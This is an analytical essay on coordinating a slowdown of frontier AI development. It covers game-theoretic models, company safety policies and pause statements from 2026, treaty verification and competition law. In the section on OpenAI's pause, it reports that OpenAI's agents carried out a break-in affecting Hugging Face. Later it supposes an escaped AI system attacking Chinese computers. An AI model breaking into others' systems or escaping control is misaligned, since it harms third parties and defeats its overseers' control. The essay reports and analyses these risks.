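If each of the others has a 50% chance of taking part, stopping unconditionally leaves a developer 5.3 units worse off on average than continuing. Signing the contract leaves it 2.8 units better off, because it cannot be the only one to stop.

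The bottom row shows that a developer still gains by staying out if the other five all sign. With these payoffs, it does better by staying out if it thinks each of the others is more than 91 per cent likely to sign. Requiring all six signatures would remove that incentive but would let any developer block the agreement. If each developer is 90 per cent likely to sign, a contract that needs five signatures takes effect 89 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for one that needs all six.

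The contract solves the problem of going first, but it does not stop a signatory from cheating in secret. It also fails if five signatories are not enough, for example because the sixth developer could build a system that endangers everyone.

### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, work out when a company should cooperate on safety if it is unsure what a rival will do. In the letters used for the weapons example, with p as the probability that the rival cooperates, it should do so when

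pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

Five changes make this more likely: greater trust (p), a better outcome from joint cooperation (R), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (S), a smaller gain from defecting alone (T), and a worse outcome when everyone defects (P). The stag-hunt version of the weapons example, in which a country had to be 90 per cent sure its neighbour would cooperate, shows how much the last four matter.

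| Change to the payoffs | Trust needed |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Joint restraint is worth 2 units more | 75% |
| Defecting alone is worth 2 units less | 75% |
| Restraint alone costs 2 units less | 87.5% |
| An open race is worth 2 units less | 87.5% |
| Restraint alone is no worse than an open race | Any above zero |

Making the race more frightening helps less here than rewarding joint restraint or penalising a lone defector. An assurance contract achieves the result in the last row, since a developer that signs without enough partners goes back to racing. But in a prisoner's dilemma, the payoff from racing while others slow (T) is larger than the payoff from joint restraint (R), so no amount of trust is enough, and somebody has to change the payoffs. For example, fines and legal liability reduce T, and customers who pay more for safe products raise R.

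Askell and colleagues add that both trust and distrust can be self-reinforcing, because a company that visibly changes how much it trusts its rivals gives them reason to respond in kind.

Trust also depends on what developers know about each other's knowledge. Suppose the heads of six companies each tell a mediator in private that they would join a slowdown, and the mediator passes this on to each of the others separately. Each head then knows that the others are willing, but not whether they have heard the same news. A head who suspects that they haven't will expect them to keep racing. A public announcement removes this doubt by making their willingness common knowledge, since everyone can see that everyone else has heard it.

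### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In the first version of its safety policy, in September 2023, Anthropic pledged to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability, and to pause development if those safeguards were not ready. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that this pledge always had an escape clause. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people nonetheless took the pledge as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

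In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. The company argues in the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this has not happened yet.

When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have little to do with rivals. It said tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models did well enough on quick tests of biological knowledge that the company could no longer argue the risk was low, but those tests did not show the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. This uncertainty would weaken any pledge to stop at a given level of danger, even if every company made the same one.

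Three commitments in the current policy depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What it must find out first |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead | What every competitor is about to build |
| All competitors with such models, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary | How safe every competitor is |
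| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | What the safeguard achieves and costs |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has already sped up AI research enough to roughly double the overall rate of progress.

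The first commitment resembles that of Fudenberg and Koh's leader, which slows down until its rival catches up. Anthropic gives up some of its lead but never falls behind. The second is a promise to match others, and it is the hardest to trigger. Suppose five competitors are safe enough, and Anthropic has a 70 per cent chance of confirming this for each. If these chances are independent, Anthropic will confirm that all five are safe enough only 17 per cent of the time, so the promise will usually have no effect even though every company deserves trust.

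Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a condition holds, and will have to use its best judgement. That leaves the decision to the company that a delay would hurt. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy with its board's approval, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026. It must publish every change, so outsiders would see if it weakened its commitments, but they couldn't prevent it. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it doesn't promise to.

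Williams and Freund say the revision reversed Anthropic's starting point. The company used to start from strict safeguards that it might relax if others did less, and now it starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do more or if it has a clear lead. They disliked the change at first but came to think that an honest statement of limits was better than a pledge the company would not keep. That is reasonable, since a promise gives rivals no assurance if they do not believe it. But they also note that a company that actually stopped under the old pledge would have shown that it took the danger seriously, and might have pushed governments to act. A published report that calls the risk too high and then justifies releasing the model would have much less effect.

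### Standards that can fall

OpenAI, by contrast, said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might relax its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared.

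Several companies could each satisfy the third condition, strict as it sounds, and together do considerable harm. In the earlier example, four careful developers with a 2 per cent risk each and a careless one with 20 per cent had a joint risk of 26 per cent. If one careful developer responds to the careless one by doubling its own risk to 4 per cent, the joint risk rises by only 1.5 percentage points, which its managers might call negligible. If all four reason this way, the joint risk rises to 32 per cent, even though each of them is still far more careful than the developer they were responding to.

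The company also applies the test itself. Its internal safety group makes recommendations, but its leadership takes the final decision.

Google DeepMind also said, in the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. When Anthropic dropped its pledge, Semafor reported that the heads of both companies had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

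These clauses are understandable in a stag hunt, where the best reply to a rival that presses ahead is to press ahead too. But they let each company do less whenever others do, so the least careful developer can lower everyone's standards. A promise to do more if others do gives rivals a reason to improve.

### OpenAI stops some of its training

OpenAI slowed down alone in the summer of 2026. Its agents had carried out a break-in whose victims included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the framework's highest level of danger in computer security. In August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that for two weeks it had halted reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that works by trial and error, on the models it meant to release next. It used the time to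 strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, a significant share of the work on Astra and computer security also stopped. Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said it was "very far from everything running back to normal".

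This is the best evidence that competition does not rule out every lone pause. OpenAI acted without any promise from its rivals, and later said that the decision had hurt it competitively. But its systems had just attacked other companies, and another such incident would have harmed OpenAI before anyone else. The two-week pause was also only about 15 per cent of a three-month lead. The episode makes it plausible that companies will stop briefly to repair a fault they can see in their own systems, but it is little evidence of whether one would pause for a year because the whole industry is moving too fast.

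### From June to September 2026

Public support for a joint slowdown grew quickly in 2026. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. It leaves open whether anyone should use those tools to slow down.

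The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. This was the statement's main achievement, because after July it was much harder for a worried researcher to believe that colleagues at rival companies were content with the pace.

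But an employee's signature does not commit the employer. Meta's chief scientist signed in July, and in September its head, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Amodei published on 12 September, proposes three steps that need not come strictly in order. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. The second and third depend on others, and he expected parts of the second to need government help because of competition law.

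Berkowitz records that the responses came within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. According to Huamani and Chan, he followed Anthropic in promising to give evaluators access, and said his company did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before addressing safety.

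In late November or early December, OpenAI went further and called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the plan, under which developers would have to show at each limit that their safeguards were adequate before continuing. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify where the first limit would be or how a developer would pass the check.

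| Date in 2026 | Step | Who had to slow down as a result |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic's call for a coordinated mechanism | Nobody |
| July | Statement by 1,171 employees | Nobody |
| July | Current version of Anthropic's policy | Anthropic, if it judges that a condition holds |
| August | OpenAI's account of its own pause | OpenAI, by its own decision |
| September | Amodei's essay and the endorsements | Nobody, though two companies promised to admit evaluators |
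| Around December | OpenAI's proposal for shared limits | Nobody |

None of these steps was an assurance contract. The endorsements named no speed, starting date or number of participants, so they were too vague for a company to break or for others to rely on. They still matter, because a contract is easier to propose once the likely signatories have all said publicly that they want its result. OpenAI's proposal comes closest to specifying those terms.

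### Does a lone pause help the careless?

Anthropic's case against pausing alone is that the lead would pass to less careful developers. With the same five developers, four of them careful, the estimated effect of one careful developer stopping depends on which systems can cause a catastrophe. If any system can, the joint risk falls slightly, from 26 to 25 per cent. If only the first system matters and all five developers are equally likely to finish first, the risk rises from 5.6 to 6.5 per cent. The increase is larger if the developer that stops was the most likely to finish first: if it had a 60 per cent chance and the others had 10 per cent each, the risk rises from 3.8 to 6.5 per cent.

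The argument is therefore strongest for a careful developer that is well ahead in a race where only the first system matters. It is weak for a developer in the middle of the field. It also assumes that the pause changes nobody else's behaviour. The pause would not raise the average risk if the chance that all the others would stop too was at least 14 per cent in the case of equal developers, or 42 per cent in the case of the favourite.

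Those figures concern a permanent stop and ignore the company's own losses. Nobody knows how likely rivals are to follow, but that probably depends on how the company pauses. If it stops without explanation, its rivals may see only an opportunity. If it publishes the evidence that alarmed it, says how long it will wait and offers to continue the pause if others join, they can consider the evidence and the offer. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the July statement that no individual actor was willing to stop alone. If everyone believes that, a company that publicly stopped alone might change more minds than another statement of concern would.

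### The race to the top

Amodei argues that a company worried about AI has a reason to build it anyway, because a successful, careful company can make its rivals compete on safety. He calls this a "race to the top". A company that dropped out would have no rivals to influence.

The history of safety policies gives this argument some support. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies copied its filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such frameworks, which also served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Government pressure might have led some of these companies to act anyway, but Anthropic published first and others recognisably followed its design.

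The practices that spread, however, demanded fairly little of companies. Anthropic could introduce its 2025 safeguards without anyone's cooperation, but it now says that the strongest ones in its earlier plans may be impossible without collective action. The best available protection against theft by a major state, for example, would probably require help from national security agencies. Imitation can therefore raise the standard of testing and filtering without getting companies to slow down, which is the most demanding form of caution. Companies can also copy each other in weakening their pledges. Williams and Freund fear that others will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to do this without adding anything in return.

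A careful competitor also adds risk of its own. Suppose that four companies each have a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, for a joint risk of 15 per cent, and a fifth with a 2 per cent chance joins the race to set an example. It has to bring each of the others down to about 3.5 per cent to make up for the risk it adds. If the others match its 2 per cent, the joint risk falls below 10 per cent and its entry was clearly worthwhile.

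This calculation leaves out speed. A strong new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that dividing the same resources among more firms brings the technology sooner and makes it more dangerous. Amodei acknowledges that AI has begun to speed up its own development, at Anthropic as well as elsewhere, so his company has helped shorten the time he now wants to extend. The race to the top gives a company already at the frontier a good reason to publish its methods and adopt strict standards, but a much weaker reason to push the frontier forward, unless it would lose its influence by staying a few months behind.

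### Could a few leaders simply agree?

Some observers doubt that coordination is as hard as the companies suggest. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk have all warned of grave danger, and they are rich, powerful and used to arranging difficult deals. On this view, if they wanted a joint pause, they could surely agree on terms and persuade most of the others they need. The events of 12 September support part of this view, since all four endorsed the same direction within a day.

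The first obstacle is that their four companies may not be enough to trigger the contract. If the six developers in it are those four, Meta and Moonshot, a trigger of five would require either Meta, whose CEO, Zuckerberg, is opposed, or Moonshot, a Chinese company. The four could set the trigger at four, but they could then slow down only by about as much as their lead over the other two.

A second obstacle is that most of the four were given their power by boards, investors or a parent company that expect growth in return. A leader who stopped development for a year might be replaced, or might lose the best researchers to a company that was still building. Musk controls his company more firmly, but he also needs capital from people who expect progress. OpenAI's halted training and postponed share sale show that these pressures leave some room to slow down.

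The four may also disagree about whose system is dangerous. If each expects its own methods to work and the others' to fail, each will want a pause that starts with somebody else. That would explain why they agreed within hours on a direction but not on a speed. Shared evidence could reduce this disagreement, though, and it does not excuse the four for failing to write down terms. A draft contract with a trigger of five would require nothing of the signatories until a fifth company joined, and the public could see which company was refusing.

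### Whose interests does a slowdown serve?

Leading companies could gain commercially from a slowdown that preserved their lead, which makes their motives suspect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when he called for pacing, and it did not delay its plans to sell shares. Karpf objects that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way, and that the government would require rivals to adopt practices Anthropic already has. Berkowitz suggests that the companies may also have wanted to avoid a crackdown whose terms they did not choose, while Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to ban the most advanced AI.

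Opponents of a slowdown have interests too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after President Trump's inauguration to tell him that "America Must Win the AI War". The companies that spread this message stood to gain from it. A company outside the leading group, such as Meta, has a reason to oppose a slowdown that would make it harder to catch up.

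Every position in the debate suits somebody, so motives cannot settle whether a slowdown is a good idea. They are more useful for deciding how much weight to give a promise. A company gives up almost nothing by voicing support, whereas OpenAI gave up training time and a share sale, at least for a while. By the same standard, Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators deserves more weight than its endorsement of global coordination, but less than a delay to a profitable model would.

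Karpf's more lasting objection is that self-regulation fails without government backing, however sincere the companies are. Askell and colleagues report evidence that supports this. American chemical companies and nuclear power operators both set up programmes to police themselves, and observers generally consider the nuclear one more successful. This may be because the nuclear operators' organisation has an agreement with a government regulator, which can monitor the programme and punish companies that ignore it.

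## What an agreement must contain

An agreement to slow down needs different terms depending on why its members might break it. In a stag hunt, members need assurance, which comes mainly from seeing what the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, they also need penalties, because a member can benefit from cheating even when it is sure the others will comply. If one outsider could build a system that endangers everyone, the members also need to get that outsider to join or be able to stop it from building the system.

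A single agreement may need all of these terms, because its members can disagree about the danger. With the payoffs used above for a race to superintelligence (10 for winning, −10 for losing and −90 for a catastrophe), a government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent wants proof that the other government is holding back. One that puts the risk at 5 per cent will hold back only if it would be penalised for cheating.

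### How much checking is enough

Inspections reduce the trust that a stag hunt requires. Suppose they catch a cheating rival with probability d, early enough for the honest side to join the race on equal terms. At a 20 per cent risk, the honest side then gets −18, as in an open race, instead of the −26 it would get by holding back alone. If p is the probability that the rival complies, restraint is the better choice when

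p/(1 − p) > (1 − d)(P − S)/(R − T).

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Trust needed at an 11% risk of catastrophe | At a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 44% |
| 50% | 82% | 29% |
| 90% | 47% | 7% |

Inspections that miss half of all violations are still useful, though they help much less when the danger is barely large enough to deter anyone. Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to matter most at the start, because trust should grow as each side watches the other comply.

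### How large a penalty

In a prisoner's dilemma, a government does better by complying when the chance of detection (d) times the penalty (F) exceeds the gain from cheating (g), or dF > g. At a 5 per cent risk, a government that builds while its rival holds back gains 5 units. If inspectors find the project early enough for others to stop it, the cheater also loses that gain, and the condition becomes dF > (1 − d)g.

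| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the cheater keeps its gain | If detection stops the project |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 | 20 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 80% | 6.25 | 1.25 |

Early detection matters even more than the table suggests if the other members could not punish a cheater once it had succeeded. They must also be willing to impose the penalty, which may reduce their trade or risk a war.

Lawsuits are one way to penalize companies. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with every safety law. Both men think liability is necessary but not enough. One reason is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a company worth 100 units has a 10 per cent chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, its expected loss in court is 10 units, although the expected harm is 100.

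### What to limit

Computing power is the easiest thing to limit, because AI chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Owners of more than 16 H100s (Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

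A rough calculation shows why the draft can ignore smaller groups of chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that. At that rate, sixteen H100s would take about 18 days to reach the monitored range and five years to reach the banned level.

The ban is strict enough to rule out a training run the size of the one for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the limit. But a fixed limit becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. If training became three times as efficient every year, after three years a run at the limit would achieve what now takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, more than GPT-4 needed. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This solves the problem in principle, but it requires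 governments to police research as well as computers.

Another option is to limit what AI systems may do to speed up their own development. One of Amodei's five principles for legislation is a "speed limit" to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei suggests a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training each model.

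A fixed waiting period between model generations slows development more as AI research gets faster. If one generation of models takes ten weeks to produce the next, a two-week wait slows progress by a sixth. If automation cut the ten weeks to two, the same wait would slow progress by half. However fast the research became, the wait would limit a company to 26 generations a year. That is still far too many for safety researchers to study, so a law would need a longer wait or one that grew with the size of the improvement.

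A limit can also depend on what tests find. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and stop certain work whenever a model fails. The developer would notify its competitors, which would stop related work too. All would resume only after studying the danger and putting adequate safeguards in place. The proposal has four versions, in which the pause relies on public pressure, a contract among developers, a shared auditor or the law.

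Developers have less reason to avoid honest testing if they agree to stop together. A company that pauses alone after a bad result gives its rivals time to catch up, which is a reason not to look too hard for dangers. If its rivals have to stop as well, it keeps most of its lead. OpenAI had no such agreement with its competitors when it halted part of its training in the summer of 2026.

### Who has to sign

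Many treaties have a minimum participation clause, under which they take effect only after enough countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controls. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed 55 countries, including industrialised ones responsible for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

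Such a clause protects early signatories and can also make free riding harder. In the earlier game without a threshold, each of five developers loses 10 units by holding back and gives each of the five, itself included, 4 units. If four hold back, the fifth gets 10 by joining them and 16 by staying out. But if the agreement needs all five, the fifth's refusal cancels it, so the fifth gets 10 by joining and nothing by staying out.

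That works only if the others would really give up. Four developers that went ahead without the fifth would still get 6 units each, so the fifth can refuse and expect them to continue. A group of three is more stable. If one left, the other two would lose 2 units each by continuing, so they would stop, and the one that left would gain nothing. Three is the largest group in which this threat can keep members from leaving, and the two outsiders do better than the members. If preventing disaster requires all five, the threat is believable for everyone, because the remaining four would gain nothing by continuing.

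A demanding entry-into-force clause also gives individual countries a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because countries including the United States and China have not ratified it. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, the treaty could not reach its 55 per cent threshold without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, after the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

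An agreement on the most advanced AI needs the United States and China, where the leading developers are. MIRI's draft agreement builds a coalition around them. The next most useful members are the countries that make advanced chips or the machines used to produce them, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. With their help, a coalition could keep a determined outsider short of computing power.

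Amodei would use similar means instead of waiting for China to sign. He would combine American safety rules with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and would block Chinese use of foreign data centres. He also wants better protection for model weights and measures against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The American government is moving in this direction. It tightened restrictions on chips and remote access in mid-November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

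Export controls may not work for long. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of the second-tier Nvidia chips it could still buy legally, because it was trying to build its own chip industry. He thought China was probably many years behind. If he is wrong, the United States could lose its main way to hold back a country outside the agreement. Controls may also deepen China's suspicion that the United States is offering restraint to preserve its lead.

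### Inspectors in the building

Much of what a pacing agreement would regulate happens inside companies, where outsiders cannot see it. Embedded evaluators would work there with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. They would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei now wants a law requiring every frontier company to admit them.

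An evaluator whom a company can dismiss gives weaker assurance than a bank supervisor, who answers to the state. Amodei's proposed legislation would partly fix this by also requiring tests by the government or by organisations it licenses. A rival country might still doubt evaluators chosen by the company's own government, so an international agreement would need inspectors whom both sides accept.

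An agreement between countries first needs a way to find the projects. Katzke and Futerman list several methods, including satellites and other intelligence, whistleblowers, outside auditors, and mechanisms built into chips. If three independent methods each had a 40 per cent chance of revealing a secret project, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 78 per cent. That chance would be lower if projects that escape one method tend to escape the others.

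Inspections can also reveal too much. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that countries often prefer an arms race because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance would expose secrets that a rival could use against them. A government that sees little danger in the race may reject inspections that a more worried one would accept. In the model, joint restraint is worth 18 units more than an open race when the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, but only 4.5 units more when the risk is 5 per cent.

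Two features of a technology affect this trade-off. Inspections can be less intrusive if military and civilian uses look different, and they reveal fewer secrets if the technology is not integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe conclude that AI meets neither condition and lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Their paper is part of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania.

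Katzke and Futerman apply the same two tests and reach the opposite conclusion about superintelligence. They agree that a treaty covering all AI would fail. But a project to build superintelligence needs enormous data centres that look different from ordinary ones, and the economy cannot depend on a system that does not exist yet. States could also train such systems away from the computers that run military AI, so inspectors would see only what they needed to.

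The argument was stronger when it was made in 2024. The companies closest to superintelligence now sell each new model to millions of customers, and a data centre built for training can also serve those customers. Inspectors looking for a dangerous project would have to examine some of the most valuable businesses in the world. They could still tell the largest training runs from most other uses of AI by their size, unless developers can get the same results with far less computing power or spread the work over many sites.

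Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from large markets. This could make later arms control easier, but a pause is meant to prevent AI from escaping human control, and knowing that a system is civilian does not make it less dangerous if it escapes.

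### Stopping a violator

Governments can stop companies within their borders more directly than by fining them. Under Amodei's principles, the American government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a defined procedure, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. If the government learns of a project in time, it can use this power to keep the company from benefiting from the model at all, whereas a fine only makes those benefits more expensive.

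No one has comparable authority over states. MIRI's draft allows members to respond to violations with measures such as trade restrictions and, in extreme cases, sabotage or armed force. Katzke and Futerman think force would rarely be necessary, because a state that understood the danger would not want to cheat, and the threat of war would deter it even if it did. Like their stag hunt, this argument depends on states gaining little from winning the AI race.

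*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on the threat of sabotage instead of an agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt used to run Google. The three argue that if one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres. Because every state can expect this, none should try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that restrains nuclear powers.

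A threat deters only if carrying it out would be better than the alternatives. Suppose an attack has a 60 per cent chance of stopping a rival's project and returning both sides to restraint. If it fails, both race. The attack also has a probability w of starting a war as bad as an AI catastrophe. At a 20 per cent risk from AI, an open race is worth −18 and attacking is worth 0.4 × (−18) − 90w, so attacking is better than racing if w is below 12 per cent. At a 5 per cent risk, w must be below 3 per cent. The threat is therefore most believable from states that fear AI most, and a government may not take it seriously if it thinks the state making it is not worried about AI.

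The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised practical objections to relying on sabotage in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A state that did so would have to strike first, on uncertain evidence about how close a rival was to success, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. The state using sabotage also could not be sure that the damage would last or that the rival would not retaliate.

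In the 2025 collection, Mueller adds that a state might attack because it wrongly believes that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. He says the rival could prevent this by protecting its facilities so that an attack would probably fail, by threatening to retaliate, or by offering benefits such as transparency and shared technology. Protecting or hiding facilities would weaken the deterrent that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on, while transparency would make an agreement easier to verify.

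James Fearon, another contributor, doubts that the winner could disarm a nuclear power at all, because the defender has too many ways to conceal or protect some of its weapons and the attacker could not test its plan beforehand. If he is right, there is less to gain from winning, and rivals have less reason to start a war to prevent it. An agreement could then rely more on assurance and less on punishment.

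### Leaving and ending

Most treaties let members withdraw. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In AI, the current public lead is also about three months. A notice period protects the other members only if inspections continue until it expires, so that nobody gets a head start.

The four proposals also differ in when the restrictions would end, as the table shows.

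| | What it limits | Who takes part | How they check | What violators face | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | Work related to a danger found in tests | Frontier companies | Tests, perhaps by a shared auditor | Criticism, a contract claim or legal penalties | When safeguards are adequate |
| MIRI's draft | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Coalition led by the United States and China | Chip tracking and inspections | Sanctions, in extreme cases force | When development no longer risks catastrophe |
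| Threatened sabotage | Bids for dominance | No signatories | Mainly espionage | Sabotage | No set end |
| Amodei's principles | Unacceptably risky models, self-improvement and the pace of progress | Companies under American law | Mandatory tests and embedded evaluators | A blocked model | No set end |

Coordinated pausing suits companies in a stag hunt, which mostly need to know that their rivals will stop too. It would do little to stop a company that would rather race, unless the law required a pause. Amodei's principles would restrain such a company if it were American. In his words, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Of the four proposals, only MIRI's draft tries to bind every capable developer, so it is the most complete and the furthest from what governments are willing to accept. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does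 not exist.

### What governments and companies have agreed so far

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, mostly concerns checking. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Mascellino describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
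- A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord sets no limit on capability or speed, and it has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start". The auditors report to each company's own board, so a company could keep every promise in the accord without its rivals learning whether it was slowing down. But the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could use those meetings to share what the auditors find.

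The United States and China have agreed on a dialogue and an emergency channel. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, both governments announced "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, in nearly identical statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent said either side should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its models. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

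Such a hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an escaped AI system attacked Chinese computers, an early call from Washington might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. But the hotline does not restrict what either country builds or let either one check what the other reports, which matters because a government may prefer to hide an embarrassing failure.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that this had "nothing to do with competition". That may be why they could agree. The commitment doesn't require either country to give up its place in the race, and neither wants a machine to start a war by itself.

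AI legislation in the United States has mostly stalled. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected Trump to veto any regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a law would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may be willing to override one because they have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

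### Competition law

Until Congress acts, companies that want to slow down together must also consider competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts treat agreements between competitors to limit what they sell especially harshly. If six AI companies promised each other not to release a stronger model before a certain date, they would be making roughly that kind of agreement. They could face fines and lawsuits for three times the damage to their customers, and in serious cases executives can go to prison.

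Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court replied, in effect, that Congress had already chosen competition, and that an industry could not overrule that choice by arguing that competition was unsafe.

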